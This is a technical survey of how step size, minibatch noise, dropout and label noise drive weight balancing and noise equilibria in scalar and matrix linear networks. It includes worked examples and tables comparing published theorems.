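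Ghosh and colleagues consider deeper networks with square layers. The last layer starts at zero and the others at a small multiple of the identity matrix. After the first step the singular directions no longer change, so the loss splits into one scalar problem for each singular value σ_i of the target. At a balanced minimum, the curvature in that problem is S_i = dσ_i^(2−2/d). If η lies between 2/S_i and 2√2/S_i and the initial weights are small enough, the gaps between the layers' squared singular values in direction i never grow. They prove that the gaps strictly shrink when the product of the layers' singular values in that direction is below σ_i. The oscillation repeatedly brings the product below σ_i, and they conclude that the gaps go to zero.

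Their experiment used a three-layer network and a 50 × 50 target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, for which the thresholds for η are about 0.031, 0.033 and 0.036. Each time η was raised past a threshold, another singular value oscillated indefinitely. With η between the first two thresholds, the second singular value also oscillated for a while before settling. In the run where all three kept oscillating, the imbalance fell steadily to zero.

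The weights become completely balanced in this regime, but the loss does not converge to zero. In a balanced two-layer scalar network with η = 1.1, both weights alternate between about 1.12 and 0.81, and the loss between 0.030 and 0.057. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using a large step size to reach the flat region and then lowering it so the weights can settle. They assume that the singular directions are already aligned, and mainly describe the final oscillation, not the approach to it.

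Gradient descent favours balance less reliably when the step size is close to the largest at which training converges. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025), Liang and Montúfar show that arbitrarily small regions of starting weights can contain points that lead to minima of arbitrarily large norm, sharpness or imbalance, and others that lead to a saddle. The points that lead to minima above the stability threshold must be exceptional, since gradient descent does not normally converge to such minima. The boundary between starts that converge and those that do not is a fractal, so a tiny change in the initial weights can change whether training converges.

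### Where the loss stops falling steadily

In Ginsburg's account, the loss falls steadily until the weights are close to the manifold, and only then does the imbalance decline, with the loss no longer steady. His convergence theorem uses a step size of about a quarter of the stability threshold, so it does not cover the behaviour described here. In the running example with η = 0.5, the loss rises in the first two steps, and these steps produce almost two thirds of the total reduction in imbalance.

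Wang and colleagues describe two phases in the opposite order. Gradient descent first moves towards a flatter region, with the squared norm falling either at every step or at every other step. It then converges to a minimum there, after which nothing drives further balancing.

The original order does hold for some modified forms of gradient descent. Arora, Li and Panigrahi prove it for normalised gradient descent, in which every step has length η however small the gradient is, and for ordinary gradient descent on the square root of the loss. If η is small, the weights first follow gradient flow, and the loss falls steadily until the weights are at a distance of order η from the manifold. They then jump back and forth across the manifold and drift along it towards lower sharpness, while the loss oscillates. The proof adds a tiny random disturbance to some steps, but experiments without it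 matched the predictions. In contrast, the steps of ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss shrink with the residual, so it can converge to any point on the manifold where the sharpness is below the threshold.

Loss can also converge without falling steadily. Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, proves this for two matrix layers from any finite starting weights, provided the step size is below a limit that depends only on the loss function. The imbalance between matrix layers can grow during training, so the proof adds correction terms to the total imbalance, measured by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the imbalance matrix, to obtain a quantity that falls at every step. It follows that the weights stay bounded and the gradients tend to zero, although the weights may circle for ever without converging. The theorem covers the cross-entropy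 loss used in classification when that loss has a finite minimum, but not the squared loss, whose gradient grows without limit as the end-to-end product moves away from its target.

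## Noise in scalar networks: data augmentation, dropout and minibatches

Noise in the gradient keeps the weights moving where noiseless gradient descent with small steps would stop. The noisy updates cancel on average, but each one reduces the imbalance between the weights by an amount that depends on the square of the update, so the reductions add up.

### How zero-mean noise reduces the imbalance

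Suppose that each step uses ε + ξ in place of the residual ε, where ξ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance σ². The update becomes

w_i ← w_i − η(ε + ξ)p/w_i.

The same ξ appears in every layer's gradient, so the terms of order η still cancel from the difference between two squared weights. Each step multiplies w_i² − w_j² by

1 − η²(ε + ξ)²p²/(w_i²w_j²).

For two layers on the manifold, this factor is 1 − η²ξ², so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step on average. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, that is 0.25% per step, and the imbalance takes about 400 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

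One step from the landing point (2.056, 0.486) shows why opposite noise values do not cancel. The weights move to (2.032, 0.383) if ξ = 0.5 and to (2.080, 0.589) if ξ = −0.5. The product falls in the first case and rises in the second, but the imbalance drops from 3.99 to 3.98 in both. As in noiseless descent, moving along the tangent in either direction reduces the imbalance.

The noise also keeps the residual itself from vanishing, which speeds up the drift a little. Near a minimum of sharpness S, one step changes ε to about (1 − ηS)ε − ηSξ, and the variance of ε settles at

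ηSσ²/(2 − ηS).

Adding this to σ² raises the average decrease in imbalance to 2η²σ²/(2 − ηS) per step. The 400 steps become about 310 near the landing point and about 360 near the balanced point. The table applies these formulas to the running example, with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

| Step | Average imbalance | Sharpness of the nearby minimum | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 0.32 |
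| 10 | 3.83 | 4.32 | 0.034 |
| 250 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 2.20 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 2.01 | 0.014 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.014 |

The two phases are easy to tell apart here because the loss falls by nine tenths in ten steps, while the imbalance takes hundreds of steps to fall. The average loss more than halves during the second phase, because the same noise causes smaller fluctuations at a flatter minimum. Under weight decay, the unregularised loss instead rises slightly in this phase.

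For two layers, the noise removes imbalance as fast as weight decay of strength λ = ησ²/2, which is 0.0125 in this example. Unlike weight decay, it does not pull the product towards zero. With three layers, the noise no longer resembles weight decay, because the rate at which it removes imbalance depends on the square of the third weight, as it does for finite steps without noise.

### Ginsburg's noise bands and theorems

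Ginsburg starts with noise augmentation, which multiplies each input by 1 + ζ, where ζ has mean zero and never exceeds some δ < ½ in magnitude. For a given ζ, the network fits its target when p = 1/(1 + ζ) instead of p = 1. In continuous time, the noise-free loss rises only while p lies between these two values. It therefore always falls outside the noise band

1/(1 + δ) < p < 1/(1 − δ),

which for δ = 0.2 runs from 0.83 to 1.25.

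Minibatches lead to a similar band. On a batch of B examples, the gradient contains p times the batch average of x², minus the batch average of xy. Both averages equal 1 over the whole normalised dataset, but on a batch they are 1 + ξ1 and 1 + ξ2. The difference then becomes ε + ξ, with ξ = pξ1 − ξ2. The pξ1 term acts like noise in the inputs and the ξ2 term like noise in the labels. The loss can rise only while p lies between 1 and 1 − ξ. Ginsburg assumes that the variance of ξ is about 1/B − 1/N for a dataset of N examples, so smaller batches give a wider band.

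The band shows where the loss can rise, not how far the weights stray. Because ξ averages to zero, the average loss in Ginsburg's continuous equation for minibatches falls even inside the band. Only the finite step size keeps the residual from shrinking to zero. At the balanced minimum with σ = 0.5, the typical residual is 0.17 for η = 0.1 and 0.016 for η = 0.001, though the band is equally wide for both.

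Ginsburg's two theorems concern finite steps. Both adapt the step size to the weights, and both conclude that the imbalance does not increase.

| | Noise augmentation (Theorem 4.1) | Minibatches (Theorem 5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the noise | δ < ½ | δ < 1 |
| Condition on the product | \|p − 1\| < δ | \|p − 1\| < δ |
| Step size η | (2/3)⁵/Σ(1/w_i²) | 1/(δ(1 + δ)Σ(1/w_i²)) |
| Factor for each difference of squares | between ¾ and 1 | between 0 and 1 |

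The proofs bound the multiplying factor in the same way as his proof for noiseless steps. Each proof covers a single step from weights that already satisfy the condition on p, and does not show that the weights still satisfy it after the step.

With minibatches, the weights often leave the region that the theorem covers, because the prescribed step size can be too large. Near the manifold, Σ(1/w_i²) is the sharpness, so the step size exceeds the stability threshold whenever δ is below about 0.37. With δ = 0.2, it is 4.2 divided by the sharpness, and each step multiplies a small residual by about −3.2. The imbalance falls on such a step, but the weights soon leave the region. A small enough step size fixes this, and the proof works equally well for any step size below the prescribed one.

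A factor between 0 and 1 does not guarantee that the imbalance converges to zero. In a note to Theorem 4.1, Ginsburg shows that the average imbalance does converge to zero if no weight ever exceeds some bound C, at a rate of roughly η²σ²/(4C⁴) per step for a small step size η. Such a bound exists while |p − 1| < ½, because the smallest weight then cannot be large and an imbalance that never grows limits all the others. Whether the weights stay in this band is again unproven. The guaranteed rate is also pessimistic. In the running example C is about 2.1, which makes it about eighty times slower than η²σ².

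### The average effect of input noise is a penalty on the product

Ginsburg presents noise augmentation as an extension of a 1995 result by Bishop, that training a shallow network with noisy inputs is equivalent to adding a penalty on its weights. If ζ has variance s², averaging the loss over the noise gives

½(p − 1)² + ½s²p².

In a network with one layer, p is the only weight, so the second term is ordinary weight decay. In a deeper network, the term penalises the end-to-end product p but does not depend on how p is divided among the layers. Gradient flow on this averaged loss still conserves every imbalance, as it does for any loss that depends on the weights only through p. Starting from (2, 0.1) with s = 0.2, it ends at a product of 0.96 and an imbalance of 3.99.

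All the balancing therefore comes from the fluctuations that averaging removes, and it happens only because the steps are finite. If ζ is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability and η = 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of e in roughly 2,500 steps. Ginsburg's conclusion that noise works like weight decay combines two effects: an immediate shrinking of the product that does not depend on the step size, and a slow balancing of the layers at a rate per step proportional to η².

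### Dropout equalises hidden units, which is not the same as balancing layers

Standard dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability θ and switches it off otherwise. Dividing the surviving outputs by θ leaves the average output unchanged. Ginsburg's theorem covers "continuous dropout", where the random factor stays between ½ and 3/2, but not this on-off version, where the factor can be zero.

The difference matters in a scalar network, where each hidden layer has one unit. Dropping any unit makes the output and all the gradients zero. If every unit survives, the output is p/θ^(d−1) times the input. The averaged loss is lowest at p = θ^(d−1), where the surviving network fits its target exactly. On data without scatter, the gradient is then zero whichever units drop out, so the weights stop changing and any imbalance between them remains. Continuous dropout has no such point, because no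 single p fits the target for every value of the random factor.

In wider networks, dropout has an additional effect. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied two-layer linear networks whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Averaging over the dropped units adds to the squared error a penalty of

((1 − θ)/θ) Σ‖u_i‖²‖v_i‖²,

where v_i and u_i are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit i. At every global minimum, the product ‖u_i‖‖v_i‖ is the same for all units, a property they call equalised. Dropout thus prefers many units of moderate influence to a few important ones.

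An equalised network can still be badly unbalanced. Suppose the contributions of two hidden units must sum to 1. The penalty is lowest when each contributes ½, which a unit can do with weights (0.707, 0.707) or (10, 0.05). Mianjy and colleagues point out that multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the whole objective unchanged.

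Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, found the same invariance at every depth. For a given end-to-end matrix, they minimised the penalty over all the weights that produce it. If the inputs are again uncorrelated with equal variance, the largest convex function below this minimum penalty is proportional to the squared nuclear norm of the matrix. Dropout can therefore favour low-rank functions. For a network with one output, dropout only shrinks the best linear function by a constant factor, as in the scalar network.

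Ziyin, Li and Meng study two-layer networks with one output, trained with both weight decay and dropout. They prove that, at the global minimum, weight decay fixes the ratio between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and the dropout noise makes the units contribute equally.

These results describe the minima of an averaged loss, so they leave out the fluctuations. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that earlier convergence theory for dropout had mostly averaged out the noise too. This averaging is not always valid. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) reports that in very wide two-layer networks, the averaged penalty appears only in limits where the learning rate is impractically small.

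The fluctuations can balance a wider network even though the penalty cannot. In a network with one input, one output and several hidden units, unit i has incoming weight a_i, outgoing weight b_i and random factor m_i. If r is the error of the thinned network, each step multiplies a_i² − b_i² by 1 − η²m_i²r². When two or more units contribute to the output, no weights fit the target for every combination of dropped units, so r keeps fluctuating and each contributing unit slowly becomes balanced.

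### The law of balance

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the drift from a continuous equation. For two scalar weights u and w, their law of balance is

d|u² − w²|/dt = −T·C0·|u² − w²|.

T is the step size divided by the batch size, and C0 is the variance across training examples of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uw. The law holds for any loss that stays the same on every example when u is multiplied by a positive number and w is divided by the same number.

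This seems to contradict Ginsburg, who writes that the imbalance "remains constant for continuous SGD", but the disagreement is about what "continuous" means. Ginsburg adds the noise to the gradient flow equation and applies the ordinary chain rule, so that the rate of change of w_i² is 2w_i times that of w_i. This rate is −2(ε + ξ)p for every layer, so the differences between the squared weights stay constant. The calculation describes weights that follow each noisy gradient along a smooth curve, which stays on one hyperbola.

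Ziyin, Li and Ueda use a stochastic differential equation, which adds an independent random displacement in every short interval. In a time dt, gradient descent takes dt/η steps. Each contributes a random displacement of variance η²σ²p²/w_i² to w_i, so the total variance is ησ²(p²/w_i²)dt. Since this is proportional to dt and not to its square, the squared displacement is too large to neglect, and

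d(w_i²) = 2w_i dw_i + ησ²(p²/w_i²)dt.

The first term, including its random part, is the same for every layer and cancels from the differences. The second, which the ordinary chain rule omits, gives

d(w_i² − w_j²)/dt = −ησ²(p²/(w_i²w_j²))(w_i² − w_j²).

For two layers, the imbalance decays at rate ησ². The variance of a gradient averaged over B independently drawn examples is σ² = C0/B, so ησ² = T·C0, where T = η/B. One step lasts a time η, so it removes a fraction η²σ² of the imbalance, as in the discrete calculation.

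Ginsburg's statement is also correct in the strict limit of small steps. Over a fixed time t, gradient descent takes t/η steps and the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about ησ²t, and this fraction tends to zero with η. If η stays fixed and t grows, the imbalance disappears. As with weight decay, the result depends on whether η goes to zero or t goes to infinity first.

A small discrepancy remains because the discrete factor contains ε² as well as σ². Ziyin, Li and Ueda recover this term for single-example batches by adding the gradient penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived for finite steps. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, instead account for the drift by averaging Barrett and Dherin's penalty over minibatches, which gives the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the minibatch gradient. For two layers, the noise part of this penalty is (ησ²/4)(w1²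 + w2²), the same as weight decay of strength ησ²/2, so the imbalance again shrinks at the rate ησ². The penalty and the second-order term in the stochastic equation describe the same shrinkage, so including both would count it twice.

The experiment in Arditi and colleagues' paper closely resembles the scalar network here. Their target is the identity function, the inputs and label noise are standard normal, and each step uses one fresh example. Their step size corresponds to η = 0.02. Four runs quickly reached the hyperbola of minima and then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started. The formulas above predict this fast approach and slow drift, since near the hyperbola the average residual shrinks by at least 4% per step and the imbalance by only about 0.04%.

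### How much the law guarantees

For the squared loss of a two-layer scalar network, C0 depends on the product p:

C0 = Var(x²)p² − 2Cov(x², xy)p + Var(xy).

If the minimum of this quadratic is positive, the imbalance shrinks at least exponentially, at a rate of T times that minimum, whatever the value of p. Ziyin, Li and Ueda conclude that the imbalance goes to zero with probability one. Weight decay adds 2λ to the rate. For deeper scalar networks, they obtain the factor p²/(w_i²w_j²) found above, so the drift between two layers can stall if another layer's weight goes to zero.

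Such a collapse can happen when the noise is too strong. Near the saddle at the origin, the logarithm of each weight in a balanced two-layer network grows at the average rate

1 − ½T·Var(xy).

The gradient pushes the weights away from zero, but random multiplication by factors above and below 1 lowers the logarithm of their size on average. If T exceeds 2/Var(xy), the second effect is stronger and the weights shrink to zero, even though zero is not a minimum of the loss. With standard normal inputs and independent label noise of variance 25, Var(xy) is 27, so training on single examples shrinks the weights to zero once η exceeds about 0.07. Strong weight decay also shrinks the weights to zero, but it does so by making zero a minimum of the regularised loss.

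The law also extends to diagonal linear networks. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) compared the minima where full-batch and stochastic gradient descent can settle. For full-batch gradient descent, stability limits only the largest value of a_j² + b_j², where a_j and b_j are the two weights for feature j, so it balances at most the sharpest pair. Stochastic gradient descent at a large learning rate balanced more of the network. In the experiments, the learning rate strongly affected the minima that stochastic gradient descent found but barely changed the sharpness of those found by full-batch gradient descent.

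### Equal kicks make the imbalance spread

These results depend on where the noise enters. Minibatch noise pushes each weight in proportion to its slope, p/w_i, so the small weights get the larger pushes. Suppose instead that every step adds an independent random kick of variance τ² to each weight. The average change in w1² − w2² is now zero, apart from the slight effect of finite steps, because both squares grow by τ² on average. The kicks also have a component along the manifold, where no gradient opposes them. The imbalance therefore makes a random walk, with a typical step of

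2τ√(w1² + w2²).

With τ = 0.01, a balanced network reaches a typical imbalance of about 3 after 10,000 steps. The steps of the walk become longer as the imbalance grows.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda ran this comparison on a two-layer scalar network. Without noise, gradient descent kept the imbalance nearly constant. Minibatch noise drove it to zero, while Gaussian noise applied equally to all the weights made it spread without limit. After 500 steps, the weights had settled into a stable distribution under minibatch noise but were still spreading along the manifold under Gaussian noise. The usual picture of training noise as heat, which shakes all the weights equally, is therefore wrong about balance.

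Kicks to the weights do balance the layers if they are temporary. Add the same random numbers to w1 and w2, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights. The average loss becomes

½(p − 1)² + ½τ²(w1² + w2²) + ½τ⁴,

which is weight decay of strength λ = τ². *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* proves that noise of this kind changes the expected gradient in a way that forces balancing at a fast rate. Unlike input noise, it balances the layers even in the limit of small steps, because its averaged penalty depends on the separate weights.

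### When the noise runs out

Minibatch noise disappears at the minimum if every example lies exactly on the line y = x. At p = 1, example n contributes x_n(x_n − y_n) to the derivative of the loss with respect to p, so every contribution is zero whichever batch is chosen. Away from the minimum, the noise is proportional to the residual, so it falls to zero as the residual does, and the drift ends.

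Little balancing happens before then. In the running example with η = 0.1, standard normal inputs, exact labels and one example per step, the network loses roughly 6% of its imbalance, compared with 1% for full-batch training. Ginsburg's assumption that σ² is about 1/B − 1/N leaves out this case, because it makes the noise depend on the batch size alone.

Error that the network cannot remove keeps the drift going. If the points scatter around the line independently of x, then C0 at p = 1 equals the variance of the scatter. The scatter adds only a constant to the loss, so it has no effect on gradient flow, but it sets the speed of the second phase. For example, scatter of variance 1 and batches of four examples drawn from a large dataset would give the value σ = 0.5 used above.

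Label noise redrawn at every step produces gradient noise even in full-batch training, so the imbalance keeps falling. Fixed label errors produce no gradient noise there, because every step uses the same data and labels.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* studies a continuous model of stochastic gradient descent when the network can fit every example. It proves that the bias caused by noise is larger the more slowly the training loss converges, because the noise acts for longer.

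### The effect of batch size

Let V be the variance, over the dataset, of each example's derivative with respect to p. For B different examples drawn at random from N, the variance of the batch average is approximately

σ² = V(1/B − 1/N).

If the residual is small, a two-layer network therefore loses an average fraction η²V(1/B − 1/N) of its imbalance per step. The table uses η = 0.1, V = 1 and N = 1,000 examples. An epoch is one pass through the data, or N/B steps.

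| Batch size | σ² | Steps to shrink the imbalance by a factor of e | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 11,100 | 1,110 |
| 1,000 | 0 | No drift from noise | No drift from noise |

A tenfold larger batch slows the drift about tenfold per step and a hundredfold per epoch, because each epoch also has a tenth as many steps. Raising the step size in proportion to the batch size would restore the drift per epoch, which depends on (η/B)² when B is much smaller than N. But the stability threshold limits how far the step size can be raised. Going from batches of 10 to batches of 100 would require η = 1, at which even the balanced minimum is only marginally stable. Ginsburg suggests making up for the lost noise with data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

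Ginsburg uses the batch-size effect to explain why large batches lead to sharper minima. In a scalar network, this explanation holds only if training is limited in length. As long as some noise remains at the minimum, training with any batch size smaller than the dataset eventually brings the weights close to balance, though larger batches take longer.

If the data allow an exact fit, the noise vanishes and the batch size can affect where training ends. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved convergence for two-layer diagonal networks with more weights than the data require, including at large step sizes. They found that the solutions differ qualitatively depending on the batch size and step size. Unlike in a scalar network, different solutions in these networks can compute different functions.

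## Stochastic gradient descent in matrix networks

In a scalar network, minibatch noise shrinks the imbalance between two layers because it always changes the smaller weight more. In a matrix network, the noise changes many entries of each layer at once, and the number of entries can differ between layers. The noise then drives the overall magnitudes of the layers' weights towards a fixed ratio that may be far from one, so it can unbalance a balanced network.

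### Equal noise instead of equal size

Take two groups of weights, u and w, that can be rescaled against each other without changing the loss on any example, such as adjacent layers of a linear network or the incoming and outgoing weights of a rectifier unit. Let N_u and N_w be the total variance of each group's gradient across the training examples, and let T again be the step size divided by the batch size. The general law of balance, which Ziyin, Li and Ueda prove for the continuous model of stochastic gradient descent, is

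d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = T(N_u − N_w).

As in the scalar case, the difference between the two groups' squared norms changes only through the average growth that gradient noise causes in each. The group with the noisier gradient therefore grows relative to the other.

This growth is self-limiting. If we multiply u by a positive number c and divide w by c, N_u becomes N_u/c² and N_w becomes c²N_w. If neither N_u nor N_w is zero, the new values are equal only when c = (N_u/N_w)^(1/4), and the law always moves the weights towards this balance. Two scalar weights have equal noise when they are equal in size, which gives the scalar law.

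Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the law to the whole imbalance matrix. Let D = W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 be the imbalance of a two-layer network, x an input and r the error vector of the network's output. At a minimum of the loss,

dD/dt = T(W2ᵀRW2 − W1XW1ᵀ),

where R is the average of ‖x‖²rrᵀ and X is the average of ‖r‖²xxᵀ. A noise equilibrium is a point where the right-hand side is zero.

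### When the norms also become equal

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the targets contain independent noise of variance ν² in every output. With n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the law becomes

dD/dt = Tν²(n_in W2ᵀW2 − n_out W1W1ᵀ).

At equilibrium, W1W1ᵀ/n_in equals W2ᵀW2/n_out. The two layers line up, but the squared norm of W1 is n_in/n_out times that of W2. The noise removes the imbalance D only when the input and output have the same dimension n, and D then shrinks at the rate Tν²n.

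For example, in a network with ten inputs, one hidden unit and one output, each label error changes ten first-layer weights but only one second-layer weight. The first layer grows until its squared norm is ten times that of the second. Unequal noise in the outputs has a similar effect even when the input and output dimensions match. The table compares balanced minima with noise equilibria for two such networks. The first network has a target vector of length 1. The second has two inputs, two outputs, the identity as its target, and label noise of variance 9 in one output and 1 in the other.

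| Network | Minimum | ‖W1‖² | ‖W2‖² | Sharpness | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten inputs, one output | Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Ten inputs, one output | Noise equilibrium | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.48 | 6.32 |
| Two inputs, two outputs | Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Two inputs, two outputs | Noise equilibrium | 1.79 | 2.98 | 3.58 | 9.54 |

The noise would move either network from a balanced solution to a sharper minimum, so Ginsburg's conclusion that noise leads to flat, balanced solutions does not extend to matrix layers in general. The noise is also not equivalent to weight decay, which always favours equal norms. When both are present, the ratio of the squared norms settles at a compromise, which is about 6 instead of 10 in the ten-input network with T = 0.025, ν = 1 and λ = 0.01.

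If the network has one input and one output but many hidden units, the noise drives every entry of D to zero. The incoming weights a_i and outgoing weights b_i then satisfy a_i a_j = b_i b_j for every pair of units. All the products a_i b_i therefore have the same sign, so the hidden units' contributions to the output don't cancel. Ziyin and colleagues point out that this happens at an exponential rate.

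For less regular data, Ziyin, Li and Ueda bound the ratio of the norms. Write N_w as uᵀC1u and N_u as wᵀC2w, where C1 and C2 are matrices that depend on the data and the current weights. At equilibrium these two quantities are equal, so

λ_min(C2)/λ_max(C1) ≤ ‖u‖²/‖w‖² ≤ λ_max(C2)/λ_min(C1),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the ten-input example, both bounds equal 10. If the input variances instead ranged from 0.5 to 2 and still summed to ten, the ratio could lie anywhere from 5 to 20. Since C1 and C2 change during training, the bounds can check a trained network more easily than they can predict one.

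The same paper proves that C1 and C2 have full rank for every rectifier unit that is active with positive probability, if the inputs and the label noise vary in all directions. In the paper's experiment, a network with 20 inputs, 200 rectifier units and 20 outputs learned to reproduce its inputs from noisy targets. The norms of its two layers became approximately equal, and the two noise terms became almost exactly equal.

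Ziyin and colleagues tested the matrix law by training two-layer linear networks from the same starting weights with different noise covariances. Stochastic gradient descent ended close to the predicted equilibria, but full-batch gradient descent missed them by more than a factor of ten. The prediction also described the hidden representations of a two-layer tanh network with 40 inputs after 10,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent.

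With three or more layers, equal norms no longer imply balance. At the noise equilibrium, each intermediate layer stretches all the directions it transmits by the same amount, and only the first and last layers stretch strong patterns more than weak ones. For example, suppose a three-layer network of 2×2 matrices has equal-variance inputs, label noise and a target with singular values 4 and 1. Its singular values at equilibrium are about (1.72, 0.86) in the outer layers and (1.36, 1.36) in the middle one. All three layers have the same squared norm, 3.68, but the imbalance between the first two is 1.1 in one direction and −1.1 in the other. A balanced network would have singular values of about (1.59, 1) in every layer. In an experiment on handwritten digits without weight decay, the intermediate layers converged to a common norm even from different starting norms, while the first and last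 layers ended with different norms.

### A test from small initial weights

According to Ziyin and colleagues, the loss falls on a timescale that does not depend on the noise, whereas the rate of drift towards noise equilibrium is proportional to T. When T is small, the drift becomes noticeable only after the weights reach a minimum, which gives the usual two phases. When T is large, the weights approach noise equilibrium early and the phases overlap.

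Corlouer and colleagues study noise during the staircase of learning from small weights. They assume that all layers stay balanced and that the end-to-end product stays aligned with the target, meaning that it is diagonal in the target's singular directions. The inputs are Gaussian with unit variance, and every step uses fresh examples. Each singular value m of the product then evolves separately towards its target s. Its average velocity is mainly the one from gradient flow,

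d·m^(2−2/d)(s − m),

and the noise adds variance to m at the rate

T d² m^(4−4/d)(2(s − m)² + ν²).

Without label noise, this rate is highest when m reaches s/2 in a two-layer network or 0.6s in a four-layer one. The noise is therefore strongest while the network is learning a pattern, and it disappears once the pattern is learned. In the experiments, stochastic gradient descent learned the singular values in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly.

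The same equation determines how m is distributed at the end of training. Without label noise, m settles exactly at s. With label noise, it keeps fluctuating around s with an approximately Gaussian distribution, whose variance for small T is

½Tdν²s^(2−2/d).

With two layers, s = 1, ν = 1 and T = 0.025, the standard deviation is about 0.16. The paper also predicts an average slightly above s, but that prediction relies on a noise-induced drift term that does not follow from the paper's own noise covariance. For two layers, the covariance instead implies an average of about s − ½Tν², slightly below s.

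The assumption that the weights are balanced rules out a second phase, so the relevant evidence comes from experiments that test that assumption. Corlouer and colleagues trained two-layer and four-layer networks from ordinary random weights. They measured the imbalance between adjacent layers both as an absolute size and as a ratio of that size to the sum of the sizes of W_kW_kᵀ and W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1}. The ratio fell during training, but mainly because the weights grew. The absolute imbalance changed little, and the networks never became as balanced as those that started balanced.

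This agrees with the conservation law of the first phase. It also means that a falling ratio is not evidence of a regularisation phase, since even gradient flow from small weights would make the ratio fall. But the experiment is a weak test of whether noise can remove imbalance. The default set-up had no label noise, so the gradient noise faded as the network fitted its target. Even with the label noise of variance 0.1 that they used elsewhere, the imbalance would shrink slowly. With their default of 12 inputs, 12 outputs, a step size of 0.005 and one example per step, the law of balance gives a decay rate of 0.006 for two layers, so the imbalance would take about 33,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

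### Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian

Fresh label noise keeps the drift going, as it does in a scalar network. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) credit three earlier papers, by Blanc, Damian, Li and their respective colleagues, with showing that label noise implicitly penalises the sharpness of minima. These results are not specific to linear networks. For the squared loss at small step sizes, the relevant measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, not its largest eigenvalue.

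The reason is that at a minimum, an example's gradient is its label error times the slope of the network's output. If the label noise has the same variance ν² in every output, the covariance of the gradient is ν² times the Hessian. The average penalty on minibatch gradients from the scalar case, η/4 times their mean squared length, then becomes

(Tν²/4) × trace of the Hessian.

The weights drift along the manifold in the direction that lowers this penalty fastest.

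In the ten-input network, this drift lowers the trace from 11 to 6.32 while the largest eigenvalue rises from 2 to 3.48. Both changes are consistent with the general theory, because a minimum can be flatter on average and sharper in its steepest direction. In the network with unequal label noise, the covariance is not proportional to the Hessian, and the trace rises as well. Ziyin and colleagues, who measure sharpness by the trace, found that stochastic gradient descent ended at sharper solutions for some data distributions and flatter ones for others.

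A lower trace can allow larger steps. In their experiment on factorising a rank-one matrix, training diverged with a step size of 0.008 from a common random initialisation. It remained stable if they first trained for 5,000 steps at 0.001 and then raised the step size to 0.008. The noise had lowered the trace during the small-step training, whereas gradient descent without noise changed it only slightly. They suggest this is one reason practitioners often begin training with small steps.

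If the data do not fix the end-to-end product, the drift can also change the function, and the results on trace minimisation by Ding and colleagues and by Gatmiry and colleagues become relevant. But as with weight decay, the general theorems do not cover low-rank solutions at singular points of the manifold. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Varre and colleagues in which label noise gradually reduced the rank of a linear network's weight matrix.

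### Shrinking weights, then alignment

Zhang and colleagues study a wide two-layer network with one output, h hidden units and n_in inputs. Each step uses one training example and adds either ν or −ν to its label. Hidden unit i has an incoming weight vector w_i, which starts with length close to 1, and an outgoing weight a_i, which starts at about 1/√h. The first layer is therefore much larger than the second.

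They describe two phases. In the first, the incoming weights shrink. In the second, the w_i turn towards the direction of the target vector θ, and the end-to-end product approaches θ. The shrinking follows from an exact identity: each step changes ‖w_i‖² − a_i² by

−η²r²((x·w_i)² − a_i²‖x‖²),

where r is the error on the noisy example. Once the network fits the noise-free target, the average change is −η²ν²(‖w_i‖² − n_in a_i²), which is the law of balance for a single hidden unit. In a wide network, the second term starts out small, so the incoming weights shrink. The term η²r²(x·w_i)² is also the square of the step that a_i takes. Zhang and colleagues accordingly attribute the shrinking of the first layer to oscillations in the second.

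They prove that, with high probability, every hidden unit leaves the lazy regime by step

384√(ln h)/(ν²η²√h).

In the lazy regime, each w_i stays within 1/√h of its starting point, and the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. A rough estimate explains the form of the theorem's escape time. An incoming weight vector of length 1 must lose about 2/√h of its squared length to escape by shrinking, and the noise removes a fraction η²ν² per step. Escape should therefore take about 2/(ν²η²√h) steps, which is about 600 times fewer than the theorem gives for h = 10,000.

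The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The width must be at least of order 1/√η, the target can be no longer than h^(−1/4), and the inputs must be bounded. The step size must be below C^(−96) for a sufficiently large constant C, which is about 10⁻²⁹ even for C = 2. The later results also require at least 1/η² training examples.

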